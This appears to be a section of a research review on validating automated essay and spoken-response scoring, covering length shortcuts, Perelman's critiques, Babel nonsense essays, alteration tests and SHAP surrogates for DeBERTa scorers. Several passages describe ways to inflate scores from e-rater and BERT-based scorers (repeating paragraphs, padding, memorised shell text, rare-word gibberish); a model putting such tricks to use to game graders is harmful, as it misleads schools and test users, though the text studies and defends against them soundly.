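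Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), in *Validity Arguments for AI-Based Automated Scores*, argue that engines should be as transparent and as relevant to the construct as is currently feasible. They concede that many cannot score very accurately without some features that are hard to explain. McCaffrey and colleagues similarly prefer algorithms that people can explain, unless a more complex one is substantially more accurate. In their social studies example, the developers choose support vector regression over non-negative least squares for its greater accuracy, although it is harder to explain to lay readers.

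Developers who accept opaque features need other evidence. The table compares the evidence developers can provide for each type of engine. Most items follow from McCaffrey and colleagues' recommendations, while Casabianca and colleagues call for the saliency reviews and reports on pretraining data.

| Subject of the evidence | Construct-based features | N-grams and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the rubric | Expert match between features and criteria | Indirect link through human ratings |
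| Meaning of the features | Comparison with annotations of the same quality | None for most features |
| Influence on the score | Expert review of weights | Tests of the model's behaviour, including saliency review |
| Group differences | Tests of each feature and of the final score | Mainly tests of the final score |
| Origin of the features | Documentation of error detectors and other components | For embeddings, a report on pretraining data |
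| Quality of human ratings | Necessary | Necessary, with less other evidence to support it |

In a saliency review, experts look at which words in a response most influence its score. One way to find these words is to delete each word in turn and score the response again. Suppose an embedding engine gives "carbon dioxide never traps heat" 0.2 points, but 1.8 points without the word "never". The negation affects the score, as it should. If deleting a polite closing remark lowered a score by as much, the reviewers would have found a fault.

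Saliency shows which words matter to the score but not why. If "furthermore" has a large influence, the engine may be using it as a sign of good organisation, of formal vocabulary or of a long essay. Saliency can also miss important passages. When an answer gives the correct explanation twice, deleting either version may leave the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Reviewers also see only the responses they sample, whereas the formula of a weighted-sum model applies to every response. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examines another approach, which uses readable features to account for an opaque model's scores.

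A report on pretraining data describes the text a language model learned from before the developer gave it any rated responses. The developer might learn from the report that this text included little writing by learners of English, or that it included the test's published sample essays. But nobody can tell from the report how either fact would change a particular student's score.

McCaffrey and colleagues also recommend two outside tests that suit any engine. Developers can submit nonsensical responses to confirm that these don't receive high scores, and they can check whether scores are related to variables that should and should not matter. These tests are useful, but they catch only the problems that developers think to test for.

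### From the construct to the machine score

None of these substitutes explains why the score should count as a measure of writing or science. Barkaoui and Woodworth call this step the explanation inference, which assumes that variation in the scores comes from the target construct. For an engine with opaque features, the argument has to rely on the human ratings. Casabianca and colleagues describe it as a chain of evidence from the construct to the rubric, then to the ratings, and then to the machine scores.

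McCaffrey and colleagues adopt Bennett and Zhang's list of the evidence needed to support human ratings. The task must draw on the intended skills, and the rubric must cover the whole construct. Raters must apply the rubric as intended, agree closely with one another and score unusual responses accurately. Their ratings should predict performance on other tasks of the same kind and be related to other indicators of the skill. All of this must also hold for each important group of test takers. Close agreement between the engine and the ratings is strong evidence about the construct only if these conditions are met.

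Even strong links can add up to a weak chain. Suppose that machine scores correlate at 0.8 with human ratings, and that the ratings correlate at 0.8 with the quality the test is meant to measure. The correlation between the machine scores and that quality can then be anywhere in the range

0.8 × 0.8 ± √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.64 ± 0.36

that is, from 0.28 to 1. It is 0.64 if the errors in the two links are unrelated. It falls to 0.28 if the engine has learned almost entirely from whatever distorts the ratings, such as a preference for long essays. If both correlations are 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.62 and 1.

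Evidence about features can help to rule out the lower end of the range without relying on the ratings. If auditors know that a score comes from grammar, organisation and vocabulary, and that the features measure these well, they have some reason to believe that the score reflects writing skill. This evidence is not conclusive, since e-rater's features are closely related to essay length, but there is hardly any independent evidence of this kind for n-gram or embedding engines. McCaffrey and colleagues likewise write that without clear direct links between features and construct, the indirect link through human scores is "even more important to establish and document".

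They also warn that if the case for the human ratings is weak, the case for the automated scores will often be at least as weak. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) similarly argues that validity arguments in general fail if an early assumption lacks support, however good the later evidence is.

The fictitious figures for the social studies test show how this could happen. Human raters reach a QWK of .85 on two of the five questions but only .53 to .59 on the other three. Two of those three have just two score levels, which may explain part of the difference. On one of them, the human scores also correlate at only .35 with the section in which students select answers. An n-gram engine could reproduce these ratings as well as possible and still give schools little information about what students know. Raters in the fictitious writing test reach .79, higher than on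 these three questions, although the engine there depends less on ratings because its features have some support of their own.

The Center for Assessment likewise calls for explicit evidence that the human scores used to train and check an engine are valid, and notes that nobody fully understands how people score. Agreement with good raters is still a natural place to start. LanguageCert, a provider of language tests, is validating its automated writing system in three phases. The first, now complete, compared the system with trained and quality-checked human markers on real test data. This comparison would not reveal any error that the markers share.

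### Trust without explicit construct validity

West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield, of the education company Turnitin, argued in 2018 that automated scoring in classrooms can be trustworthy without explicit construct validity. They think the traditional defence of automated scoring, based on hand-designed features and psychometrics, is poorly suited to newer algorithms and everyday teaching. They propose a separate framework for evaluating classroom scoring systems and apply it to Turnitin's Revision Assistant, which scores students' drafts and comments on them.

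Mayfield and Butler, in *Districtwide Implementations Outperform Isolated Use of Automated Feedback in High School Writing*, describe a program that highlights two relatively strong and two relatively weak sentences in a draft, which the student then revises and resubmits. Specialists with teaching experience prepare the writing prompts, each with a fixed genre, rubric and range of school grades. Teachers cannot add their own prompts, because the scores might then be unreliable and the comments might not fit the rubric. Mayfield and Butler contrast this with products that accept any prompt but give generic, surface-level feedback.

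That contrast is a fair criticism of general construct-based models, whose features can be easy to explain and still miss most of what a particular assignment asks for. Turnitin's safeguards reduce the risk of applying the model to unfamiliar tasks by controlling where schools use it, not what it contains. Madnani and Cahill (2018), who worked at ETS, also argue in *Automated Scoring* that an operational scoring system takes more than the most accurate model on a public data set. But restricting the prompts does not show that the model rewards the right qualities on those that remain.

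Mayfield and Butler also report results from 33 California high schools, where students wrote 170,651 drafts in 2016–17. Passing rates on the state's English test rose by 3.3 per cent in districts that had adopted the program districtwide, compared with 0.7 per cent statewide. Schools in districts that had adopted it only partially did no better than the state average. The districtwide adopters made significant gains in reading, speaking and the share of students with top scores. Writing, which the program teaches, was not among the measures with significant gains.

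Schools that used the program more did not improve more, and none of the schools had been randomly assigned to use it. Mayfield and Butler suggest that the district's training and support, or simply its commitment to the project, may explain the gains. The results are therefore encouraging about the consequences of a districtwide programme, but they are weak evidence that the scores measure writing skill.

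For low-stakes use, ETS's position is closer to Turnitin's than it first appears. McCaffrey and colleagues do not require construct-based features for their low-stakes social studies test, where an n-gram engine scores the answers alone once it is in use. But content experts approve the rubrics and two raters score every response in the field test, so the case for automated scoring still begins with the construct and the human ratings.

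A single wrong score does little harm in a classroom, because a teacher can overrule it and the student can revise the draft. Wrong advice is more serious, because students use it to learn what good writing is. If the program marked sentences as weak because they were short, thousands of students might lengthen them, and their rising scores would make the advice look successful. Trusting feedback therefore requires some evidence about why the program rates one sentence above another, even when the stakes are low.

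In an admissions test, unlike in a classroom, the applicant cannot revise the essay, no teacher who knows the applicant's work reviews the score, and coaching companies have a strong incentive to find out what the engine rewards. A testing programme could not explain a failing score to an applicant by pointing to vetted prompts and well-trained teachers. The Turnitin team makes its claim for classroom use only. To extend it to admissions, a testing programme would need much stronger evidence for its human ratings and would also need people to review disputed scores.

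## How do scoring models come to reward things the test is not meant to measure?

On most timed tests, longer essays get higher ratings, partly because fluent writers with plenty of ideas write more than those who struggle to find them. A scoring model that gives longer essays higher scores may therefore be measuring what it should. But if test takers can raise their scores just by adding words, the model is rewarding something the test is not meant to measure. A coaching company that wanted to raise scores without teaching anyone to write better would probably try adding length first.

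Ordinary test essays cannot show which of these is happening. Suppose that all the essays in a training sample resemble these three invented ones.

| Essay | Supported points | Words | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 4 |

One model starts at 1 and adds a point for each supported idea. Another starts at 1 and adds a point for every 100 words. Both match all the ratings, and their scores have the same correlation with length. If a test taker pastes the text of essay 1 into the answer box three times, the result has 300 words but still only one supported idea. The idea-counting model gives it a 2, and the word-counting model gives it a 4. The word-counting model relies on a shortcut, an easily computed property used in place of the quality it accompanies.

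### Why training favours length

A program can count an essay's words exactly, but it can only estimate how well the essay develops its ideas. This difference can shift a scoring model's weight from development onto length, even when raters ignore length.

Suppose that raters reward only development, which correlates at 0.8 with their ratings and at 0.7 with length. Length then correlates with the ratings at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, purely because well-developed essays tend to be longer. If a program could measure development perfectly, regression on the two standardised properties would give length a weight of

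(0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0

A real development feature contains error. If it correlates at 0.6 with true development and its errors are random, it correlates at 0.48 with the ratings and at 0.42 with length. The weights become

development: (0.48 − 0.42 × 0.56) / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.30

length: (0.56 − 0.42 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.44

The model now gives length more weight than development, although no rater in the example cared about length. Length carries information about development that the development feature misses, so using it improves predictions for ordinary essays. But it also lets test takers raise their scores by padding their essays. Real raters may also prefer long essays, which would increase the weight further.

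Something similar seems to happen in neural networks that take in raw text or sound. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, explain that how much such a network relies on a property depends both on how well the property predicts the training scores and on how easily the network can extract it.

### Thirty-seven copies

ETS itself ran an early test of how far people could exploit this. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest possible from a human reader.

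NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the American association of English teachers, summarises the other results. Human readers were within one point of each other on 92 per cent of the essays, but e-rater was within one point of the readers on only 65 per cent. Because people wrote these essays to defeat e-rater, the results don't show its ordinary error rate. The writers found it easier to inflate a score than to lower one. Some got inflated scores by reusing key phrases from the question while merely agreeing with a statement they were supposed to analyse. The essays that e-rater underrated had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

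The study, which predates e-rater V.2, concluded that nobody should use the program without human scorers. ETS then added a safeguard. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

Copying should also raise scores less under the features that Attali and Burstein describe for version 2. An essay with a single supported point might get credit for two more if the program labelled the copies as new points, but the organisation feature stops counting at three. The average length of the parts would stay the same, and so would the two content features, because the count of every word, including the most frequent one, rises in the same proportion. The grammar feature would improve because e-rater adds 1 to the number of errors. A 100-word essay with one error has a rate of 2/100, while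 37 copies of it have a rate of 38/3,700, which is about half as high, and further copies would barely lower it.

With these changes, crude repetition no longer raises a score. They are less effective against ordinary wordiness, because a writer who lengthens each paragraph still increases the average length of the parts. Attali's equal-weights score addressed the problem more directly, since it depended less on length than the usual e-rater score.

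### Perelman's case

Les Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the tests are at fault as well as the scoring engines. His paper *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* brings together results from College Board reports, another researcher's study and his own assessments at MIT. He reports the share of the variance in human scores that essay length accounts for, which is the square of the correlation between length and score.

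| Writing conditions | Variance shared with length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | .63–.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | About .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | .32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essays, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | .13 |

Perelman argues that when students have to write immediately on a subject they may never have considered, they differ mainly in how much they can write. When they have time or know the subject, they differ in other ways, and length stops predicting the score. On this view, scoring engines do well on timed essays because testing companies have chosen a task in which length predicts the score.

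The comparison does not isolate time, because the students, questions and raters also differed. Word limits also matter, because if nearly everyone writes close to 1,250 words, length varies too little to predict much, whatever readers think of it. But the range in the table is wide enough to conclude that the relation between length and quality depends on the task, so a weight for length that suits 25-minute essays will probably be wrong for coursework.

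Both sides of this dispute accept that a program using only length can agree closely with human raters. Attali and Burstein wrote that such a program could agree with raters almost as well as other raters do but is clearly not valid, and they took this as a reason to choose meaningful features. Perelman replies that these features still measure length indirectly. He points out that Attali and Powers found organisation and development so closely related to word count that it could be substituted for both.

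He also describes engines as programs that "imperfectly count errors and count words and characters with unerring precision". In the regression example above, this difference in precision is what lets length take weight from a better but noisier feature. However, his claim that the agreement rests almost entirely on length goes too far. E-rater's scores in the NAEP study correlated with length at .81 and .84, which leaves about 30 per cent of their variance unexplained by length.

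Perelman objects that the vocabulary features reward "plethora" over "many" and "egregious" over "bad". Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, cite an experiment in which Bejar and colleagues used a program to replace up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores did not change. Test takers who memorised fancy synonyms would therefore usually gain nothing, although replacing more words might have a larger effect.

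### Essays made of nonsense

Perelman later worked with students on Babel, a program that takes substitution much further. It turns a few keywords into grammatical gibberish full of long, rare words. One of its sentences, for an essay on snow and holidays, reads "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

Cahill and her co-authors, two of them from ETS, generated 106,239 Babel essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, lowered many of the scores to 3, which was still far higher than the essays deserved. On tests such as the GRE and TOEFL, an essay with a large gap between its e-rater and human scores would normally have gone to further raters, and ETS would have discarded the machine score, but a practice service with no human rater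 lacks this protection.

Babel essays score high because the score is a weighted sum of features. They have no spelling mistakes, many transition words and a very sophisticated vocabulary, and each of these adds to the total. Their values on one vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real essays, but the formula has no term that penalizes implausible values.

Cahill and colleagues used this peculiarity to build a detector, a classifier trained on e-rater's features. It separated Babel essays from real ones without error on 41,260 test essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays by real test takers, it flagged 90 across the five writing tasks (the abstract's figure of 76 covers only one task). Raters had given all but one of the 90 a score of 1 or judged them unscorable, so the flag would hardly ever inconvenience an honest writer.

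The flag works well on Babel essays, but test takers could not run Babel in an examination room. The developers acknowledge that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text are a harder and more realistic case. They tried a general measure of whether an essay's words belong together, based on the average similarity of the words' embeddings. It separated Babel essays from real ones almost completely on an opinion task, but much less well on a task that asked for a summary of two sources. They also acknowledge that the process is one in which critics find a strategy and developers then try to block it. Blocking strategies one at a time does not show how much an engine rewards milder versions of them in ordinary responses.

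### Word count and speaking time

Test takers can pad a spoken answer by continuing to talk. Gao and colleagues looked for signs that models reward this, using models trained on the Speak & Improve corpus, which contains recordings of English learners on an online practice platform. The learners answered personal questions, gave opinions, described diagrams and responded to questions on a topic. Raters scored each part from 1 to 6. The training set has 6,642 submissions and the evaluation set 300.

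For the text model, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on transcripts from a speech recogniser and averaged their predictions. The audio model was wav2vec 2.0, which works directly on the sound. For comparison, they also prompted Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, to score the transcripts without training on the ratings.

Their test for a shortcut compares two correlations. A model has one, by their definition, if its scores are much more strongly correlated with a property than the raters' scores are. These are the results:

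| | Raters' scores | Word count | Number of different words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | – | .659 | .680 | .450 |
| Text model | .758 | .872 | .911 | – |
| Prompted Qwen | .755 | .733 | .792 | – |
| Audio model | .612 | .780 | – | .705 |

The text model exceeds the raters by .21 on word count, and the audio model exceeds them by about .26 on speaking time. Gao and colleagues conclude that both models rely too much on length.

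To reduce this reliance, they changed what the model optimises in training. Earlier methods penalise a model if its score changes when a particular input, such as length, changes. But ModernBERT receives tokens and wav2vec receives a sound wave, so length is not an input to either of them. The new method works on the scores instead. Training minimises

−ρ(M, H) + λ · ρ(M, Z)

where M is the machine score, H the human score, Z the property and ρ the rank correlation, which compares the order of the responses on two measures. Ranks put scores from 1 to 6 and word counts above 100 on an equal footing. They also change in jumps, which training by small adjustments can't handle, so the program uses a smooth approximation. A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to make its scores independent of Z.

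The text model's correlation with word count fell to the raters' level at a λ of about 0.13, and Gao and colleagues describe its accuracy at that point as still competitive. The audio model's correlation with speaking time fell to the raters' level at a λ of about 0.17, with a moderate loss of accuracy. With stronger penalties, accuracy fell more steeply in both models. A testing programme might accept that loss if it feared cheating more than ordinary error.

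Gao and colleagues also checked whether the penalty was selective. It barely affected the scores' correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, a rough sign of clear pronunciation, until λ was high. But it lowered the scores' correlation with the number of different words as well as with the total number of words. The researchers expected this because the two counts correlate at .953. The effect is partly undesirable, since a speaking test should measure range of vocabulary.

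### Does a higher correlation prove a shortcut?

A model's scores should normally correlate more strongly with response length than a rater's scores do, even if the model is perfect. Human ratings, unlike a good model's scores, contain variation that nobody could predict from the response, such as a rater's momentary severity. This variation is unrelated to length, so it weakens the correlation between length and the ratings.

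The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a least-squares model has used all the information in a response about the rating. Its errors, H − M, then have no correlation with its own scores or with any property Z of its input, since it could otherwise use that correlation to predict better. It follows that Cov(H, Z) = Cov(M, Z) and Cov(H, M) = Var(M), so

corr(H, M) = Var(M) / (σ_H σ_M) = σ_M / σ_H

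corr(M, Z) = Cov(H, Z) / (σ_M σ_Z) = corr(H, Z) × σ_H / σ_M = corr(H, Z) / corr(H, M)

The model's correlation with the property should therefore equal the raters' correlation divided by the model's own correlation with the ratings. For the text model and word count, this gives .659/.758, or about .87, and the observed value is .872. For the number of different words, it gives .90, and the observed value is .911. The match is approximate because Gao and colleagues published rank correlations, and the formula applies to ordinary ones. Still, the formula predicts that a well-fitted model with no particular bias toward length would show nearly all of the text model's apparent over-reliance.

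The same calculation makes e-rater's correlations with length in the NAEP results look less suspicious. They were .81 and .84, compared with .57 and .66 for the raters, but values of at least .78 and .88 were to be expected given how well e-rater's scores matched the ratings.

For the audio model and speaking time, the formula gives .450/.612, or about .74. The observed correlation of .705 is lower, but this doesn't rule out over-reliance on speaking time, because the formula doesn't really apply to this model. Word count alone correlates with the ratings at .659, compared with .612 for the model, so the model has not used all the information in the recordings. By the usual regression formula, a weighted sum of two measures, speaking time and the recogniser's confidence, would correlate at about .72 with the ratings and only about .62 with speaking time. The audio model is less accurate and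 more dependent on speaking time than this simple alternative, which is a better reason to suspect a shortcut than the comparison with raters.

Qwen's results raise a similar doubt about the text model. Qwen matched the raters almost as well as the text model did, and its correlation with word count was .14 lower. A model can therefore reach this level of accuracy while relying less on length, though Qwen is also far larger.

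Even without a shortcut, the excess correlation can matter when programmes stretch the scores to match the spread of the ratings, as e-rater V.2 does. For responses one standard deviation longer than average, raters' scores would average .66 standard deviations above their mean if the relation is linear. The text model's unstretched scores would average the same, since .872 × .758 is also .66, but stretching would raise that average to .87. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, these responses would get about a quarter of a point too much, and equally short ones would get about a quarter of a point too little. Lowering the correlation to the raters' level would remove this error from stretched scores but create the opposite error in unstretched ones.

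None of these calculations shows what would happen if a learner simply talked for longer. Gao and colleagues did not pad or repeat any responses, so their penalty may reduce the reward for padding or may only reduce the correlation. Finding out would require changing the length of a response without changing its quality.

### Altering the responses

In an alteration test, the researcher changes responses in a way that should have a known effect on the score, then has the model score them again. Repeating an answer adds no ideas, so it should leave the score the same or lower it. For subtler changes, such as cutting redundant sentences, raters can score both versions. Any change in the model's score beyond the change in the raters' scores is the model's error.

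Walsh and Ivan (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that Ravindran and Choi (2025) appended a copy of each response to itself and scored it with a model built on a transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. The average score rose by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, although the model had no explicit feature for length. Because the copy added no new content, this gain is direct evidence of a shortcut, which correlations in ordinary responses could not provide. It came more than twenty years after the essay with 37 copies. Walsh and Ivan's own scorer, built on features extracted by a language model, gave slightly lower scores after the same change.

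*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Kumar, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of failing such tests. A model is overstable if its score hardly changes after large changes to the essay, and oversensitive if small changes to the essay alter the score a great deal. An older engine showed overstability when McGee reordered sentences and the scores stayed the same.

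Kumar and colleagues found both faults in neural scorers, including ones that use BERT. A few words largely determined the score regardless of context, as if the models had only a list of the essay's words. The models also associated words that had occurred mostly in essays with a particular score with that score, wherever the words appeared. Adding a few words changed the scores of about 95 per cent of the essays. That figure counts changes of any size, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of students could gain a whole score level this way.

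The finding is surprising because other research has shown that BERT's embeddings contain information about grammar. But training on ratings does little to make a model use this information if few ratings in the sample depend on it. A richer representation makes it possible to score meaning, but single words may still be the easiest way to predict the ratings.

An engine's design gives some idea of how repeating a response's text will affect its score. If an n-gram model records only whether each sequence is present, the score would barely change, since the copy adds no new sequences except a few where the two copies meet. If the model also has length bins, doubling the text moves the response up one bin, and the effect is the difference between the two bins' weights. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program would cut off a copy added after a long essay, and only shorter responses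 could gain.

Cahill and colleagues describe a study by Higgins and Heilman of three open-source engines that had performed best in the 2012 short-answer competition. Higgins and Heilman made answers longer, added words from the question and inserted general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple tricks had a large effect on scores, but the size of the effect varied greatly between engines. Knowing an engine's design was not enough to predict the effect, so such predictions need testing.

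In an alteration test, a high score for a doubled answer shows that people can exploit the model, but not that it scores honest students inaccurately, because doubled answers are unlike anything in the training sample. A model might also give doubled answers low scores and still score naturally wordy students too high. Researchers can check for this by editing real responses and having people rate the edited versions.

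### Other signals and the features that carry them

Length is the best-studied shortcut, but topic words, spelling, dialect and memorised phrases can also affect scores when they should not. How each of these affects scores depends on whether the engine uses construct-based, n-gram or embedding features.

| Signal | Construct-based features | N-grams | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | Similarity to the vocabulary of rated essays | A weight for each word | Also related words that no rated response contained |
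| Spelling | A named error rate | Character sequences found only in misspellings | Unusual word pieces, with no entry reserved for errors |
| Dialect | False alarms from error detectors | Words and phrases common in one group | Any mixture of wording and grammar |
| Memorised phrases | More essay parts, fewer errors per word | Weights for the phrases themselves | Also reworded versions of the phrases |

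Topic words are partly legitimate evidence, because a good answer about burning coal will probably mention carbon dioxide. The problem arises when a model gives credit for the word even if the answer does not express the idea. Perelman gives the example of "entrepreneurship", which might appear in many top-scoring essays on a given question. E-rater's content features would then reward the word even in a meaningless sentence. An n-gram model could reward it more strongly, because it gives the word its own weight.

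A scoring model can lower a science score for misspellings even if every rater ignored spelling. Suppose students who write "dioxyde" also tend to know less chemistry. The sequence "xyd" then occurs mainly in answers with low ratings, and the n-gram model gives it a negative weight. A student who understands the greenhouse effect but misspells the gas would lose points because other students who made the same mistake knew less chemistry. An embedding model can learn the same association from the pieces it splits the word into.

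Dialect raises a similar problem with grammar. A student who writes "the gas don't let the heat out" has the science right, but e-rater's grammar feature would probably count an error, because "gas don't" hardly ever occurs in edited text. A developer who knows about this can leave the grammar feature out when scoring science, but can't do the same with n-gram and embedding models, which have no grammar feature.

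Construct-based engines are most vulnerable to memorised phrases. Testers call the generic framework that some candidates learn by heart "shell text", a term that Ramineni and Williamson list among the keywords of their study of group differences on the GRE. Suppose a 200-word essay has seven grammar errors. With one added to the error count, its error rate is 8/200, or 0.040. A memorised introduction and conclusion totalling 100 words, with no errors, would lower the rate to 8/300, or 0.027. They would also give the essay the conclusion it lacked. In the invented e-rater example, a conclusion was worth 0.7 points, and the formula would add the same amount for one that fits any topic.

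N-gram models can reward or penalise such phrases, depending on the training data. If strong writers in the training sample used "in the final analysis", the phrase would gain a positive weight. If raters had recognised it as part of a shell and marked it down, the weight would be negative. A developer can at least search for the exact words of a known shell. An embedding model may respond in the same way to a paraphrase. This would help to catch disguised shells if raters had marked shells down in the training sample, but would reward them if raters had not.

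Repairs also depend on the kind of engine. To stop spelling from affecting a science score, developers of a construct-based engine can set the weight of one feature to zero. Developers of an n-gram engine could delete the character sequences and keep only whole words, but some students would be worse off, because "dioxyde" would then share nothing with "dioxide" and would earn no credit. An embedding engine has no separate spelling feature to delete. Correcting the spelling before scoring, as c-rater did, can help with all three kinds of engine if the corrector identifies the word the student meant.

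## Can a readable account of the score be recovered?

Some developers want the accuracy of an opaque model but also need to give reasons a teacher could follow. They can leave the model as it is and construct an account of its scores afterwards, or they can have a language model judge a few qualities from the rubric and then use those judgments in a regression whose weights anyone can read.

### Saliency maps and surrogates

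A saliency map highlights the words in a response that most influence its score. Developers can find these words by deleting words one at a time, as in a saliency review. Casabianca and colleagues describe another method that uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly.

The two methods can disagree about a word's importance. Suppose a word has a strength of 1 and the score is three times that strength, up to a maximum of 2. A slight change in strength leaves the score at 2, so the gradient is zero and the word looks unimportant. Deleting the word, however, lowers the score to 0. Casabianca and colleagues warn that such explanations are not always useful and need evaluation themselves.

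A saliency map explains the score of one response in terms of its words, while a surrogate model explains scores in general in terms of named features. To build a surrogate, a developer scores several thousand responses with the opaque model, measures features such as sentence length in the same responses, and fits a second, more readable model that uses those features to predict the opaque model's scores rather than human ratings.

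Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the opaque model's scores. A common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the opaque model's score for response i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's and ȳ is the opaque model's average. If the opaque model's scores have a standard deviation of one point, an R² of .90 means that the surrogate typically misses them by √0.10, or about 0.3 points. High fidelity does not make the scores right, because a surrogate can reproduce a bad model perfectly.

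### How SHAP divides a prediction between features

When a surrogate is too complex to read directly, developers often summarise it with SHAP values. These divide each prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain.

A hypothetical surrogate has two features, cohesion and accuracy, each either high or low. It predicts a score of 2 if cohesion is low, 3 if only cohesion is high, and 5 if both are high. If the four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is (2 + 2 + 3 + 5)/4 = 3. For an essay that is high on both, SHAP has to divide the 2 points above this average between the two features.

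The program keeps some of the essay's feature values and fills in the others from a background sample of essays:

| Values kept from the essay | Predictions after filling in the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Cohesion | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Cohesion adds 1 point if it comes first (from 3 to 4) and 1.5 if it comes second (from 3.5 to 5). Its SHAP value is the average over the two orders:

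cohesion: ½ × [(4 − 3) + (5 − 3.5)] = 1.25

accuracy: ½ × [(3.5 − 3) + (5 − 4)] = 0.75

The two values add up to the 2 points. With more features, the average covers every possible order. Developers usually rank features across a whole test by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many responses. The ranking therefore shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers scores.

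Filling in feature values from other essays can create combinations that no real essay has. If two features overlap, their shares of the credit for the score depend on which of them the surrogate model happened to use.

### Six scoring models and 61 features

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Michael Hemenway of the testing company Pearson and Edward Wolfe of the University of Iowa checked fidelity before interpreting any features. They used English essays from grades 6 and 8 on three prompts, with about 12,700 responses to each. Raters had scored each essay for Expression (development, organisation and style) and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage).

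Hemenway and Wolfe trained a separate DeBERTa model for each trait on each prompt, six in all. The models' QWK with human scores was between about .78 and .89. They then measured 61 features in every essay and tried four ways of reproducing DeBERTa's scores from those features.

| Use of the 61 features | R² across the six models | Responses used for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of six groups chosen from theory | .33–.57 | Same as for fitting |
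| Averages of clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Scores from a factor analysis | .43–.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest on all the features | .81–.95 | Held out |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. The forest had the highest fidelity for all six models, even though it was the only one tested on held-out responses, which is a harder test.

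The forest is much less readable than the surrogates it beat. It has 100 trees, each with up to ten levels and 1,024 end points. People can understand its inputs, but they need SHAP to summarise how it uses them. SHAP therefore summarises a model that itself only approximates DeBERTa, leaving 5 to 19 per cent of the variance in DeBERTa's scores unexplained.

The comparison also doesn't show that simpler surrogates must fail. The other three methods reduced 61 features to at most ten numbers before fitting a regression, which discards information. The clustering method grouped features by the absolute size of their correlations and then averaged each group, so features that move in opposite directions could cancel out. An ordinary regression on all 61 features would have been a useful fifth method. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the forest did better because it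 can represent nonlinear relationships and interactions or because it kept the features separate.

### What the important features measure

Cohesion strength was the top feature in all six SHAP rankings, and response completeness was always near the top. The Expression and Conventions models shared 17 of their 20 most important features on the first prompt, 15 on the second and 18 on the third. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 61 features would share six or seven on average.

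The traits differed more in how much weight the shared features received. Vocabulary and range of expression mattered more for Expression, and clause length, readability and control of sentences mattered more for Conventions. Some overlap is reasonable because students who develop their ideas well often write accurate sentences too.

The names of these features need the same scrutiny as e-rater's. Cohesion strength combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Response completeness is the number of sentences divided by five, up to a maximum of 1. Both prominent features therefore partly measure length, and someone who read only their names might conclude that DeBERTa gives higher scores to connected, complete writing when it may be giving them to responses with more sentences.

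Other feature names describe what the program computes less accurately. The program calculates "average word frequency" from the length of the words, not from how common they are. "Word-form consistency" is the share of words that appear in their dictionary form. By that measure, "the dog chase cat" would score 100 per cent and the correct "the dog chases cats" only 50 per cent.

### One researcher's map from features to rubric

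Hemenway and Wolfe also asked how far the important features matched the rubrics. One researcher listed in advance which features belonged to each part of each rubric. For each model, they took the 15 features with the highest importance and calculated

A = importance of the listed features among the 15 / importance of all 15

A was 90 to 95 per cent for Expression and 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions. The second result looks alarming, since it suggests that a model for grammar and mechanics takes little account of either. Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate:

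- The features may measure grammar and mechanics too poorly to show their influence. The grammar check, for example, looked only for certain errors of subject–verb agreement.
- The researcher's list may have left out features that do belong to Conventions.
- DeBERTa's Conventions scores may really depend on broad qualities such as cohesion and completeness.

The result can depend heavily on which features are on the list. Suppose that cohesion strength carries 45 per cent of the importance among the top 15 features for Conventions, and that the listed features carry 15 per cent. A second researcher might argue that linking sentences requires control of complex structures, which is part of the Conventions rubric, and add cohesion strength to the list. The listed features' share would then rise from 15 to 60 per cent, although neither DeBERTa nor the forest had changed.

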